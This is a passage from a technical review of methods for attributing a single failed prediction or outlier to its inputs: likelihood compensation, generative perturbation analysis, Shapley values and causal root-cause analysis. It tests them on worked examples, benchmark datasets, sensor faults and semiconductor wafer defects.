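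LC needs neither the training data nor the model's internal workings. It does need the noise variance σ² and the scale of each feature, which Idé and colleagues estimate from a batch of test cases rather than a single failed one. If the batch is too small, the analyst has to supply σ² from prior knowledge.

Some deviations cannot be removed by any correction to the input. A random forest averages targets from its training data, so it can never predict more than the highest of them. If the observed target is higher than that, the search stops near an input where the prediction no longer rises. The scores then describe the change needed to reach the nearest peak in the prediction rather than the target, so an analyst should check whether f(x + δ) matches the target before interpreting them.

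### Generative perturbation analysis

LC returns a single correction without any indication of how certain it is. Generative perturbation analysis (GPA), which Idé and Abe introduced in 2023, treats the correction as an unknown quantity with a probability distribution. It assumes that the target arose in this way:

- The target follows a normal distribution with mean f(x + δ) and variance 1/λ.
- Before anyone sees the target, each δᵢ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/η.
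- The precision λ is also unknown and follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities, with parameters a₀ and b₀.

Averaging over all possible values of λ turns the normal distribution of the target into a t-distribution with 2a₀ degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails and so allows for occasional extreme noise. GPA then looks for the most probable δ by minimising

(η/2) Σ δᵢ² + (a₀ + ½) ln(1 + [y − f(x + δ)]² / (2b₀)) + ην Σ |δᵢ|.

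Idé and Abe added the last term to obtain shorter explanations. The search follows the same steps as in LC. The main difference is the logarithm, which levels off as the remaining deviation grows instead of getting steeper like squared error.

This difference matters for extreme errors, as the running example shows. The table gives the corrections for the input in case B with η = 1 and no lasso penalty. GPA uses 2a₀ = 11, as in Idé and Abe's experiments, and b₀ = 5.5, so the noise scale is 1.

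| Target y | LC | GPA |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | (1.33, 0.67) | (1.34, 0.67) |
| 12 | (4.00, 2.00) | (3.60, 1.80) |
| 20 | (6.67, 3.33) | (1.40, 0.70) |
| 40 | (13.33, 6.67) | (0.62, 0.31) |

GPA gives nearly the same correction for a miss of 20 as for a miss of 4, and a smaller one for a miss of 40. Beyond a certain point, GPA's assumptions make extreme noise more plausible than features far from their true values. This inference is reasonable, and arguably better than LC's correction, which moves X₁ by 13 standard deviations. But the scores no longer reflect the size of the error, so an analyst who sees a small correction could wrongly assume the error was small.

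After finding the most probable correction, GPA computes a separate distribution for each feature's correction. These distributions approximate the joint distribution that a full Bayesian analysis would give, which is hard to read when there are many features. To compute each one, Idé and Abe hold the other corrections at their most probable values, vary δᵢ over a grid of perhaps 100 points, and rescale the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. A feature that hardly affects the prediction gets a wide, flat curve around zero, while an influential one gets a narrow peak.

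Holding the other corrections fixed makes the peaks too narrow when one feature can compensate for another. In case B, raising X₁ by 0.5 has the same effect on the prediction as raising X₂ by 1, so the data cannot determine which should change. If the noise variance is known to be 1, the true standard deviation of δ₁ is 0.58 with η = 1, while the approximation gives 0.45. With η = 0.1, Idé and Abe's default for a single case, these become 1.47 and 0.49. A narrow GPA curve therefore shows only that δᵢ is well determined if all the other corrections are right.

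### Tests on known functions

On the sinusoidal benchmark, where Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients gave the same scores for every target, GPA's scores change. With very small penalties, the correction to x₁ at the input (½, 0) is

δ₁ = (1/π) arccos(y/2) − ½,

and the correction to x₂ is zero. This gives −1/6 for a target of 1, 0 for a target of 0, and 1/6 for a target of −1. LC gives the same values. Both methods thus produce the pattern that Idé and Abe consider ideal.

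At this input, x₂ has no influence on the prediction, so the search had only one feature to change. At (0, 0), the same function is at its peak of 2. If the target is 1, moving either x₁ or x₂ by ⅓ in either direction removes the deviation, so there are four equally small corrections. All the slopes at (0, 0) are zero, so the random start in step 2 determines which correction the search finds. One run could assign the whole score to x₁ and the next could assign it to x₂. Rerunning the search from several starting points would reveal this, but the published algorithms do not include that step.

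On the "Mexican hat" function, the first feature's LC score also changed with the target, following the horizontal distance between the observed point and the curve.

### The diabetes patient and the house prices

With real data, nobody knows the right correction, so the published examples mainly show how to read the scores. The Diabetes dataset has 442 patients, ten features such as body-mass index and blood pressure, and a numerical score for disease progression. Idé and Abe trained a neural network on 80% of the patients and examined the largest outlier among the rest. The network predicted a much higher progression score than this patient had.

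GPA's largest corrections were −0.81 standard deviations for body-mass index and −0.55 for s5, a blood measurement. Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients all gave body-mass index a positive score. These results are compatible. The Shapley value indicates that the patient's body-mass index raised the prediction above the average. Unlike the Shapley value, GPA's correction takes account of the patient's actual outcome, and it indicates that body-mass index would have to be lower for the model to predict such mild progression.

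The wording about the number needs more caution. Idé and Abe write that the patient would have looked normal if "a little skinnier", while Idé's slides describe the same result as a "much lower" body-mass index. This patient was already doing better than the model predicted, yet the paper presents the correction as a hint about how things could be changed for the better. Losing weight would bring the prediction closer to the outcome, but there is no reason to think the patient needs to lose weight. Large errors were also to be expected, because the network was a modest predictor. In *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, a network trained on the same data explained only 54% of the variation in progression.

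In the same paper, Idé and Abe noticed that the LC scores for the diabetes patient looked like LIME's with the signs reversed, and asked whether the two were systematically related. The formula for linear models suggests they are, because each correction is roughly the slope times (y − f(x)). LC and LIME therefore have opposite signs when the prediction is too high and the same signs when it is too low.

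The Boston data cover 506 districts, each with 13 features and the median house price as the target. For the largest outlier, LC and GPA both pointed mainly to the average number of rooms and the percentage of residents with low social status. The correction for rooms was negative because the houses had too many rooms for such a low price. Reducing the average number of rooms by about half a standard deviation would place the district among the bulk of the data. GPA also gave each feature its own curve, whereas BayLIME, a Bayesian version of LIME, gave every feature a curve of the same width.

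Idé and Abe offer two readings of this outlier. A buyer might see a bargain, while a modeller might suspect that the random forest had not learned how rooms and social status affect the price. The scores are the same in both cases, and Idé and Abe acknowledge that the scores may not settle which reading is right. In his talk, Idé answers "Probably yes" to the question of whether the house is a bargain, which goes further than the evidence supports.

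The second Boston outlier shows a practical advantage of LC over Shapley values. Idé and Abe recomputed the Shapley values with ten random background samples of 100 districts each, and the standard deviation of the score for the number of rooms exceeded the score itself. LC avoids this source of error because it doesn't use a background sample.

The California data contain 20,640 small areas. For the largest outlier, LC gave the highest score to median income, which was too low for the value of the houses. The average number of people per household was also far from its mean, but it hardly helps explain the deviation. LC gave it a score of almost zero because household size has little effect on the predicted value.

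Idé and Abe also used GPA to find a single correction shared by the three largest California outliers. The clearest result was a narrow peak at a negative value for latitude, meaning that such expensive houses would be less surprising further south. This is informative about the model, but the corrected inputs may not exist. California's coast runs south-east, so a coastal district moved due south could end up in the Pacific.

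### Agreement with other methods

Idé and Abe compared each method with GPA on the five largest outliers in each of the three datasets. The table shows two of their four measures for LC and for Shapley values. The first is the share of features in GPA's top quarter, by size of score, that are also in the other method's top quarter. The second is the share of features whose signs do not conflict between the two methods, where a score of zero never counts as a conflict.

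| Dataset | LC: same top features | LC: no sign conflict | Shapley: same top features | Shapley: no sign conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 80% | 92% | 67% | 69% |
| California | 80% | 97% | 100% | 68% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 100% | 80% | 62% |

Shapley values and GPA shared most of their top features, and in California they shared all of them in all five cases. This overlap is not very surprising, since a feature on which the model relies heavily tends to have large scores under both methods. An analyst who only wants a shortlist of features to inspect may lose little by using SHAP scores. The signs agree less often, as one would expect when only GPA takes the target into account.

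These percentages measure agreement with GPA, not accuracy, so a method that found the true source of an error would score lower wherever GPA missed it. The figures are also unstable because each dataset has only five outliers. In *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, Idé and Abe ran the same comparison with LC as the reference. LIME's sign agreement on the California dataset was 48% there, compared with 95% in the GPA paper, although LC and GPA agreed with each other on 97% of the signs. The outliers or the trained models probably differed. If most of the five predictions were too low in one experiment and too high in the other, the link between LC and LIME would produce this kind of reversal.

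### The office building

The most practical test concerned the office building in India whose energy data Idé and colleagues had used to study LIME+. They worked with a part of IBM that sold building-management services, and first interviewed ten professionals about the explanations they needed. The professionals most wanted to know how uncertain a forecast was and to diagnose unusual events afterward.

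A commercial tool predicted the building's hourly power use from 12 features describing the weather and the time. Idé and colleagues first checked the assumption that the errors were Gaussian. The distribution of power use had two peaks, one for the day and one for the night, but the deviations had a single peak and were close to Gaussian.

They then computed one correction for each day by replacing the first term of the LC objective with its average over the day's 24 hours, so the correction describes what was odd about the day as a whole. The anomaly score was high on 2 October and from 18 to 20 October. Around Thursday 19 October, the time of day and the indicators for Saturday and Sunday had the highest LC scores. This means the model would have predicted the day's power use better if its inputs had marked the day as a weekend.

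The 19th was a national holiday, and many employees were also away on the surrounding days. The 2nd was a holiday too. Idé and colleagues concluded that the equipment was probably working properly and that the model had failed because its calendar features did not include holidays. They report that the professionals greatly appreciated this kind of insight. IBM later included LC in a software product.

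This is the best evidence that LC can be useful, because the calendar confirms the explanation independently of the method, but it covers only one building and one month. Nobody measured whether the professionals reached a diagnosis faster or more often with LC than without it, and someone who looked up the dates of the anomalies might have found the holidays at once. Idé and colleagues also set the penalties η and ν to give the number and size of scores that the professionals liked.

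The corrected input was not a possible day, either, because a Thursday cannot be partly a Saturday and partly a Sunday. The explanation worked because a person understood what the impossible correction had in common with a holiday, for which the model had no feature. A correction does not necessarily identify a fault in the features it changes, and this one did not.

### How much depends on the settings

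The penalties determine which of the many possible corrections counts as the smallest. The table shows the corrections for case B when one or two settings change at a time. The model, input and target stay the same, and all corrections are in standard deviations.

| Setting | Correction | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1, η = 1, ν = 0 | (1.33, 0.67) | 3.33 |
| weaker ridge penalty, η = 0.1 | (1.57, 0.78) | 3.92 |
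| noise estimate doubled, σ = 2 | (0.89, 0.44) | 2.22 |
| lasso penalty added, ν = 1 | (1.33, 0.17) | 2.83 |
| lasso penalty only, η = 0 and ν = 1 | (1.75, 0) | 3.50 |
| X₁ recorded in units a tenth as large | (0.04, 1.96) | 2.04 |

In the last row, the numbers recorded for X₁ are ten times larger, as they would be after a switch from centimetres to millimetres. The same adjustment to X₁ then counts as a much larger change, so almost all of the correction is made in X₂. Rescaling every feature to a standard deviation of 1 prevents this, but that is also a choice, because it assumes that a change of one standard deviation is equally plausible in every feature. A thermostat reading, for example, may be far more likely to be wrong than the day of the week.

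Idé and colleagues call the lasso strength the most important setting and say that users have to tune it by hand to suit their business. For GPA, Idé and Abe started from default values and adjusted them if any of the distributions looked inconsistent with the most probable correction. Both practices let an analyst keep changing the settings until the explanation looks sensible. Reporting the scores for several settings would guard against this.

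The standard penalties also treat each feature separately, so they do not account for correlations between features. If X₁ and X₂ in case B had a correlation of −0.9, a high value of one would nearly always come with a low value of the other, but the correction would still be (1.33, 0.67). The corrected input would then lie about 4.5 standard deviations from the average, using a distance that accounts for the correlation. LC would be explaining a target four standard deviations from the prediction with an input that was at least as unusual. Idé and colleagues allow for penalties that exclude impossible regions, but the user has to know where those regions are.

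Models with many inputs pose a related problem. Idé and Abe point out that LC resembles adversarial training, in which engineers search for tiny input changes that make a model's predictions as bad as possible. LC searches for changes that make a bad prediction good, and it may succeed for equally uninteresting reasons. The network for the house in Ontario has 480 inputs. If a linear model had as many, each with a slope of 1, LC with η = 1 would remove nearly all of a deviation of 4 by changing every input by 0.008, which is too small a change to mean anything.

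### Corrections are not shares of the deviation

Unlike Shapley values, corrections do not add up to a known total. In case B the corrections add up to 2, while the deviation is −4. Each correction is also in the units of its feature, so in the original units their sum would mix rooms with percentages. A score of 1.33 is how far X₁ would have to move, not how much of the error that movement accounts for.

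For a linear model, multiplying each correction by the feature's slope gives the second quantity. In case B, the change in X₁ raises the prediction by 2.67 and the change in X₂ by 0.67, which together make up the 3.33. By this measure, X₁ matters four times as much as X₂, not twice as much.

For other models, an analyst can combine the two methods by computing baseline Shapley values with the corrected input x + δ as the reference. These values sum to f(x) − f(x + δ), which is approximately the deviation if the correction succeeds. In case B they are (−2.67, −0.67). They depend on the target because the reference input does, so the deviation-insensitivity theorem does not apply. They are additive, but every weakness of the correction also affects them.

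### Later work

The people who invented LC and GPA ran all the experiments on them described here. They also chose the outliers, tuned the penalties and, when comparing methods, used their own scores as the standard. The mathematical claim that the scores respond to the target does not depend on these experiments, but the claim that they are more useful than the alternatives does. An independent test would insert known errors into the inputs of several models and record how often each method found them, as Takeishi did for anomaly detectors.

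The inventors' later work on semiconductor manufacturing takes other approaches. In 2025, Miyaguchi, Idé and colleagues returned to Shapley values with a version for sequences of process steps. Slides from IBM (2025) describe potential loss analysis, which scores a manufacturing step by assuming that all later steps go as well as possible. Like LC, it searches over inputs, but it looks for the best achievable outcome rather than the inputs that would match an observed one.

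*AR-Pro* (2024) presents a method for making corrected inputs realistic in anomaly detection. It locates the abnormal part of an input, such as a region of an image, then repairs it with a diffusion model, a type of generative model that can produce convincing normal examples. The repaired input must have a lower anomaly score and still resemble the original. The method has no separate target to match, so in its current form it does not explain a failed prediction. A version that held y fixed could replace LC's penalties with a learned model of which inputs are plausible, but it would need the training data that LC was designed to work without.

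## Does a score that responds to the deviation find its cause?

In case B, likelihood compensation changes X₁ by 1.33 and X₂ by 0.67, but both scores should be zero because neither feature caused the deviation. The model is correct, so the deviation is the noise with its sign reversed. The same holds for any model that has learned the true relation between the features and the outcome, provided the noise is independent of the features.

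This objection applies to every method that gives features large scores when the deviation is large. The ordinary SHAP scores are (0, 0) in case B only because both features are at their means, so those zeros don't count in SHAP's favor. In case A, the scores would be (2, −1) even if noise had caused the whole error.

The objection also assumes that the model is correct and the recorded inputs are accurate. Someone with a single failed prediction doesn't know whether either assumption holds, and if an input is wrong, it makes sense to attribute the deviation to it.

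### Five causes of the same error

Noise is one of at least five things that could have produced the numbers in case B.

| Source | What happened | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Chance added 4 to the outcome | Nothing that anyone could fix |
| Wrongly measured input | X₁ was 2, but its sensor jammed at 0 | The sensor |
| Omitted variable | A third variable, missing from the model, added 4 | The choice of features |
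| Wrong label | The outcome was 0.4, but someone entered 4 | The recorded target |
| Poor model | Outcomes near (0, 0) average 4, but the model learned 0 | The model |

All five produce the same input, prediction and target, so a method that uses only these and the model gives the same scores for each.

| Method | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-based Shapley values | 0 | 0 |
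| Squared error of the expected prediction | 0 | 0 |
| Expected squared error | −4 | −1 |
| Log-likelihood of the target | −3.86 | −1.91 |
| Expected prediction with the target known | −2.27 | −1.07 |
| Likelihood compensation | 1.33 | 0.67 |

If noise caused the error, the first two rows are right, and the last three direct the analyst to features that played no part.

If the sensor for X₁ jammed, the last three rows correctly give X₁ the larger score. LC's correction is also in the right direction, but it is 1.33 when the sensor was off by 2, and it changes X₂ needlessly. If the sensor for X₂ had jammed instead, with a true value of 4, X₁ would still have had the larger score, because the order reflects how strongly each feature usually influences the outcome.

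An omitted variable that is independent of the features acts just like noise. If an omitted variable has an effect similar to a feature's, LC can give a useful clue, as when it treated a holiday at the office building as a partial weekend. In case B, no feature stands in for the missing variable, but LC still produces the same correction.

None of the methods in the table scores the target, because they all take its recorded value as given. The log-likelihood scores do indicate that 4 is a surprising outcome for such ordinary inputs, which is as good a reason to check the label as to check the features.

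A generative score might reveal only one source of the deviation, a poor model, if the analyst estimates the probabilities from data rather than from the model. If outcomes near (0, 0) average 4 in the data, this target would look ordinary, which would point to the model as the source. LC would still search for another input at which the model predicts 4.

To decide among the five sources, the analyst needs to know how often each occurs. Suppose that a database fault occasionally replaces one value in a record with the corresponding value from an unrelated record. A target of 4 is about 269 times as probable if the fault replaced X₁ as it is if the record is intact. The factor is 39 for X₂ and 321 for the target, so a wrong target fits the data slightly better than a wrong X₁.

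The odds depend on the fault rates as well as on these factors. If the fault affects X₁ in one record in 1,000, and nothing else goes wrong, noise is still the more likely explanation by almost 4 to 1. If it affects one record in 100, the fault is more likely by almost 3 to 1. The scores in the table are the same at both rates.

### A causal model that gives the noise a score

The methods described so far cannot attribute a deviation to noise because noise is not a player in the Shapley game. *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers* (Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues, 2022) makes it a player. The paper opens with the example of a slow website that depends on several other services, so the delay may begin in the site itself or in one of those services. In a hypothetical case from the paper, the method attributes 58% of the anomaly to the web service and 40% to the database.

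The method has four steps.

1. Draw a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects.
2. Write each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term of its own. In the running example, X₁ and X₂ have no causes in the graph, so each equals its noise term.
3. Calculate the value that each noise term must have had in this case.
4. Replace some of the noise terms with random draws, recompute how probable such an extreme outcome is, and share out the changes with Shapley's formula.

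The quantity to be shared is an outlier score,

S(y) = −ln P(an outcome at least as extreme as y).

A score of 5 means that about one case in 148 is as extreme, whether extremeness is measured by distance from the mean or by any existing outlier detector. Scores for different variables are therefore comparable.

In case B, an outcome at least 4 away from the mean has a probability of 10.2%, so the outlier score is 2.28. This time the method gives the largest score, 4.85, to the true cause, the noise in Y. It gives −1.97 to X₁ and −0.60 to X₂. These scores are negative because the features' average values made an extreme outcome less likely.

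These numbers explain why the outcome is extreme, not why the prediction missed it. But an analyst can apply the same calculation to the deviation. In case B, the deviation has an outlier score of 9.67. The calculation attributes all of it to the noise in Y and none to the features, as the objection requires.

An earlier preprint, *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019), introduced a simpler measure, the conditional outlier score, which leads to the same answer here. The score measures how unexpected a variable's value is given its direct causes. In case B, it is 9.67 for the outcome and zero for both features.

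Attributing the deviation to the noise term still does not identify which of the five sources caused it. Budhathoki and colleagues write that an unlikely noise value means either that the equation did not hold for this case or that the noise behaved unexpectedly. If the sensor for X₁ had jammed at 0, step 3 would still produce a noise value of 4, and the method would attribute the sensor's fault to the outcome's mechanism. Distinguishing a sensor fault from a fault in the mechanism would require another variable in the graph, such as a second reading of X₁.

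The scores also measure rarity, not the size of an effect. In an appendix, Budhathoki and colleagues consider an outcome Y = αX + noise in which X and the noise have the same distribution and happen to take the same value. Each receives half of the outlier score, even if α is 10 and X accounts for ten-elevenths of the outcome. (The printed derivation is missing a factor and gives unequal shares.) They find this counterintuitive but expect it to fade as the number of variables grows.

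### How well it works, and what it assumes

To test the method, Budhathoki and colleagues generated 1,000 random causal graphs with linear equations, each with at least ten variables upstream of the target. In ten test cases per graph, they set between one and five noise terms to 3–5 standard deviations and used the method to rank the causes. It ranked them better than a simple list of the most unusual variables did, both in first place and across the top ten. Its advantage shrank when they deleted arrows from the graph before fitting the equations, but even with 40% of the arrows missing it did no worse than the simple list. They warn against relying on this robustness, since equations of the wrong form could do more harm than missing arrows.

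They also explained four days of extreme flow in March 2019 at a station in England just below where three rivers meet. The method attributed nearly all of the excess to the stations upstream. That is sensible, but the test was not demanding, because the equation they used adds up the upstream flows.

The method requires the causal graph, the equations, and the ability to recover each noise value from the data. The equations can be hard to obtain because data alone may not determine them. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two yes-or-no variables. The second variable could be a fair coin toss, or it could record whether the first variable differs from a fair coin toss. Both rules produce the same data, so no amount of data on these two variables can show which rule is true, yet the first variable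 is a cause only under the second rule.

Okati and colleagues therefore remove the requirements one at a time, but they look for a single root cause instead of dividing responsibility among several. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a mild anomaly is unlikely to cause a much stronger one. For example, if a cause has an outlier score of 2, the probability that a normally working mechanism would produce an effect with a score of 10 is at most e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000. A sharp rise in the score along a causal path thus marks the place where something new went wrong. One of their algorithms looks for this rise and needs only the causal graph. Another picks the variable with the highest score and needs no graph.

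The comparison of these algorithms used simulated systems of 50 variables, with a fault of 2–3 standard deviations in one variable. The three most accurate were the algorithm that looks for the sharpest rise, the full Shapley method, and an older algorithm that traces anomalies back through the graph. Picking the highest score was less accurate but improved with stronger faults. The equations may therefore add little for someone who needs only the main cause.

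Other researchers have relaxed different assumptions. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) allows the fault to lie in the connections between variables as well as in the noise terms. Schkoda and Janzing (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs*, need no graph and allow variables to influence each other in a loop if the equations are linear. Their method returns a shortlist containing the root causes and any direct causes that share a loop with them. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) discusses replacing Shapley values with integrated gradients on the noise terms, starting from a noise value typical of normal operation.

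The analyst must also know what normal noise looks like. *Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes with the Heteroscedastic Noise Model* (2022) argues that this is difficult in medicine. If the reference data include many sick patients, an illness no longer counts as extreme, and the total to be explained shrinks even though the disease works the same way.

### Tracing a prediction error upstream

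The causal methods above explain an extreme outcome. *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues, 2024) adapts the approach of Budhathoki and colleagues to a failed prediction. The method adds the prediction error to the data as a variable, estimates a causal graph from the data, and computes Shapley values for the noise terms.

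Their main simulation also tests LC and GPA, which they did not invent. It has three features: X₁ and X₃ influence X₂, and X₂ alone is enough to predict the outcome. The researchers trained a forecasting model on 10,000 time steps, then added a disturbance of 20 to X₁, which spread through X₂ to the outcome. They repeated this 50 times. Their method gave X₁ the highest score, whereas LC, GPA, LIME, expected integrated gradients and the Z-score almost never did. Most of them scored X₂ highest.

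LC and GPA look for the inputs that would have to change to bring the model's prediction closer to the target. X₂ is a reasonable answer here, because a model that can predict from X₂ alone may hardly use X₁. But someone who wants to repair the system needs to find X₁, and no method that looks only at the prediction function can trace the disturbance back to it. The result also comes from a single design, which suits a causal method well.

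Yokoyama and colleagues also tested the method in a simpler simulation, where it had to trace an extreme outcome to its cause using a causal graph with one to three false arrows added. It found the cause in about 66% of cases when the fault had a size of 0.5, equal to the average of the ordinary noise, and in 99% when the size was 0.9. The number of false arrows made almost no difference. The method performed poorly when a fault was small or when the faulty variable had no effect on the outcome, and it assumes that no hidden variable influences several of the others.

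They also examined the five largest errors in a forecast of the water flowing into the Taisetsu Dam in Hokkaido. Their method ranked two upstream locations first, which fits the geography. However, the Z-score did the same without using the target or the model, and nobody knows the true causes of these errors.

### When a Shapley score blames a healthy sensor

Faulty sensors allow a cleaner test because a researcher can create the fault. In the study where Shapley scores attributed a fault to a healthy sensor, Blum and colleagues used the value function v(S) = −ln p(x_S), where p is the density of the readings from the sensors in S under normal conditions. Improbable readings therefore have a high value. They compared two ways to decide whether sensor i is faulty. One checks whether its Shapley value exceeds a threshold, and the other checks whether v({i}), which uses only that sensor's reading,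 exceeds a threshold.

The two tests are provably identical when the sensors are independent. The joint density is then a product of separate densities, so its logarithm is a sum, and adding sensor i contributes v({i}) whichever sensors are already known. The average over all orders is therefore also v({i}), so computing values for every coalition is unnecessary.

The Shapley test and the one-sensor test differ when the sensors are dependent. Blum and colleagues simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and added an error only to the second. As the error grew, the Shapley test's false-alarm rate for the first sensor approached one, while the one-sensor test's rate stayed constant because the first sensor's readings had not changed.

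For example, suppose the healthy sensor reads 0, its average, and the faulty one reads 5 standard deviations above its own average. Leaving out constants, the faulty sensor's reading has a value of 12.5 on its own and the healthy sensor's has a value of 0, but together they have a value of 34.7. The joint value is higher because correlated sensors rarely disagree this much. Shapley's rule splits the additional 22.2 equally, so the healthy sensor scores 11.1 and the faulty one 23.6.

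The faulty sensor still ranks first. In a game with two players, the difference between their Shapley values equals v({1}) − v({2}), so both methods produce the same ranking. The false alarms come from comparing each score with a threshold, and an analyst who looks only at the top of the list would not be misled in this example.

Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, repeat the analysis with a better value function, which compares the probability of the readings with and without the fault. The two tests are again identical for independent sensors and different for correlated ones. Fang and Blum also conclude that the Shapley test is better when the correlation is strongly positive and worse when it is strongly negative. The claim about negative correlation cannot be right, because reversing the scale of the healthy sensor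 turns a positive correlation into a negative one without changing any probabilities. Their proof assumes that a certain coefficient is positive, but that coefficient has the same sign as the correlation.

Their formula for the Shapley score allows a direct calculation. With a correlation of 0.8 or −0.8 and a fault of 1.5 standard deviations, the Shapley test is wrong in 12% of cases and the one-sensor test in 23%. Here the healthy sensor helps because its reading indicates what the faulty one should show. This advantage depends on knowing in advance that only the first sensor can fail, which the 2025 value function does not assume.

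### Technicians' labels for two equipment faults

Tests on real faults are rare because someone has to label the variables involved. Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, obtained such labels from technicians for two faults. The first was a failing temperature sensor in a device that controls airflow in an office building (12 variables, 406 abnormal observations). The second was a small aircraft's fuel pump that partly failed in flight (16 variables, 448 abnormal observations).

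For each fault, they trained an anomaly detector and explained its output with integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME. In the technicians' label, the relevant variables have equal weights that add up to 1. The attribution error is the average absolute difference between a method's scores and these weights.

| Explanation | Airflow device | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 7.5% | 6.0% |
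| SHAP | 13.1% | 7.4% |
| LIME | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| Zero for every variable | 8.3% | 6.3% |

The last row is not in the paper but follows from its formula. An explanation that attributed the deviation to no variable would have scored better than SHAP and LIME on both faults and come close to integrated gradients. This is partly because the measure counts both attributing the deviation to the wrong variable and failing to attribute it to the right one as errors. Even so, the small percentages do not mean that the methods usually found the fault.

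The ranking of the methods is more informative, but the comparison may not be fair. Sipple and Youssef started integrated gradients from the normal case closest to each anomaly, whereas SHAP commonly averages over a broad background. In Takeishi and Kawahara's tests, Kernel SHAP did slightly better than integrated gradients once it also used similar normal cases as references. The lead of integrated gradients in Sipple and Youssef's results may therefore come more from the choice of reference than from the method. Their detectors also had no separate target, so the results apply only indirectly to failed predictions.

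### Scores as a guide to action

Those who attribute deviations to inputs can reply to the noise objection that a score can be useful without being a causal claim. Idé and colleagues present the LC correction as a suggestion for an action that might bring an unusual case back to normal. Their intended users lack the data to build a causal model but know the building or factory, and Idé and Abe expect them to combine that knowledge with the scores when deciding what to do. Sipple and Youssef take a similar view, in which the algorithm lists symptoms and the technician infers the cause.

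Budhathoki and colleagues answer that actions derived from a prediction model are not necessarily causal. Idé and Abe define the task as finding how far each input is "responsible" for the anomaly, and that wording also suggests a causal reading.

The reply holds when the action changes a record. A technician who reads that X₁ should have been higher can check the sensor, and if X₁ was really 2, correcting the entry removes the error. When the action changes the model, the score can also help, provided that someone understands the system, as someone did at the office building.

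The reply fails if the user acts on the system. Suppose noise caused the error in case B and an operator follows the LC correction by physically raising X₁ by 1.33 and X₂ by 0.67. The prediction rises from 0 to 3.33, but the outcome rises by the same amount, from 4 to 7.33. The deviation is still −4, and the outcome is further from its average than before. LC keeps the target fixed while it changes the input, which is right for correcting a mistake in the data but not for physically changing an input that influences the outcome.

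The consequences of a wrong answer also matter. Rereading a sensor takes a few minutes, so a score that ranks the right sensor near the top is useful even if the error often turns out to be noise. But replacing a pump or changing a patient's treatment helps only if the input caused the problem.

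## How should a single failed prediction be diagnosed?

Analysts often start diagnosing a failed prediction with a SHAP plot because standard software draws one in seconds. SHAP scores explain the prediction rather than its deviation from the target, so it can be a mistake to attribute the error to the feature with the largest score.

Case A shows why that is a mistake. Its SHAP scores are (2, −1) whether the target is 1, which the model predicts exactly, or 5, which is 4 above the prediction. If the score of X₁ were grounds for blaming it for the error, it would also be grounds for blaming it when the prediction is correct. When the target is 5, the prediction is too low, although X₁ raised it. *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, a review of heart damage from cancer drugs, warns of the same confusion in medicine. A feature with a high SHAP value influenced the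 model, but the value does not explain why a particular patient fell ill.

The score shows how far the feature's recorded value moved the prediction from the base value, which helps if the analyst already knows that the recorded value is wrong. Suppose X₁ was really 0 but a faulty sensor recorded 3, while X₂ was 1. The prediction is 7, and X₁ has a score of 6. In this additive model, the prediction would fall by 6 if X₁ were at its average, so the false reading accounts for nearly all of the prediction. A SHAP plot can also reveal that a model relies on information it should not have been given, such as a billing code that a hospital enters only after the diagnosis.

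In both situations, the analyst already knows from another source that the feature is suspect. A sensor stuck at its average value scores zero, so a low score does not show that a feature is correct. If the correct reading is available, rerunning the model with it is more direct than relying on any score.

### Defective wafers in Albany

The difference between explaining a prediction and explaining a fault matters a great deal in chip factories. Chips are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon that go through hundreds of process steps. Miyaguchi and colleagues investigated a burst of one type of defect at the Albany NanoTech factory in New York State. Their data covered 572 wafers, 51% of them defective, and 23,498 kinds of measurement. The factory measures only a sample of wafers at each step, so 94% of the values were missing, leaving about 1,400 per wafer.

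The team tested each measurement separately, but none stood out as a likely cause of the defects. They then trained a logistic regression on all the measurements to predict the probability that a wafer was defective and explained its predictions with a new method, Trajectory Shapley Attribution.

Ordinary Shapley values average over every order in which the features could become known. Most of these orders make no sense in a factory, because they include wafers that went through a late step without the earlier ones. Trajectory Shapley Attribution uses only the order of manufacture. It starts with every measurement unknown, reveals them one at a time, and credits each with the change in the predicted probability p:

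sᵢ = p(x₁, …, xᵢ, rest filled in) − p(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, rest filled in).

The method fills in a missing value by averaging the values of other wafers. Wafers travel through the factory in batches called lots, and a wafer gets more weight if it shared more steps in the same lot with the wafer that is missing the value.

The scores add up to the prediction with every measurement known minus the prediction with none known. Miyaguchi and colleagues call this the sum rule, which is the efficiency property under another name. According to their theorem, only one way of weighting the coalitions that respect the order of manufacture satisfies this rule. Using a single order also makes the method fast, since a wafer needs at most 23,499 predictions. But it loses symmetry. If two steps do harm only in combination, the later one gets the whole score, whereas ordinary Shapley values would split it equally.

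Miyaguchi and colleagues list deviation insensitivity among the weaknesses of Shapley values, and they write that people diagnosing defects often most want to understand f(x) − y. But their value function is the predicted probability of a defect, so the observed defect never enters the scores. Limiting the calculation to one order doesn't change that, because each score is still a difference between two predictions.

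The classifier caught 80% of the defective wafers and classified the other 20% as good. Suppose that for one of the missed wafers, the predicted probability of a defect starts at 0.60. It falls to 0.55 when the film thickness is added, to 0.25 with the etch depth, and to 0.20 with a later measurement, so the scores are −0.05, −0.30 and −0.05. An engineer who read these scores as a diagnosis would inspect the etching tool, because the etch depth has the largest score in magnitude. But that score means that the etch depth did the most to lower the predicted probability of a defect. The scores explain why the model predicted a good wafer, and they would be the same for a wafer with the same measurements that really was good.

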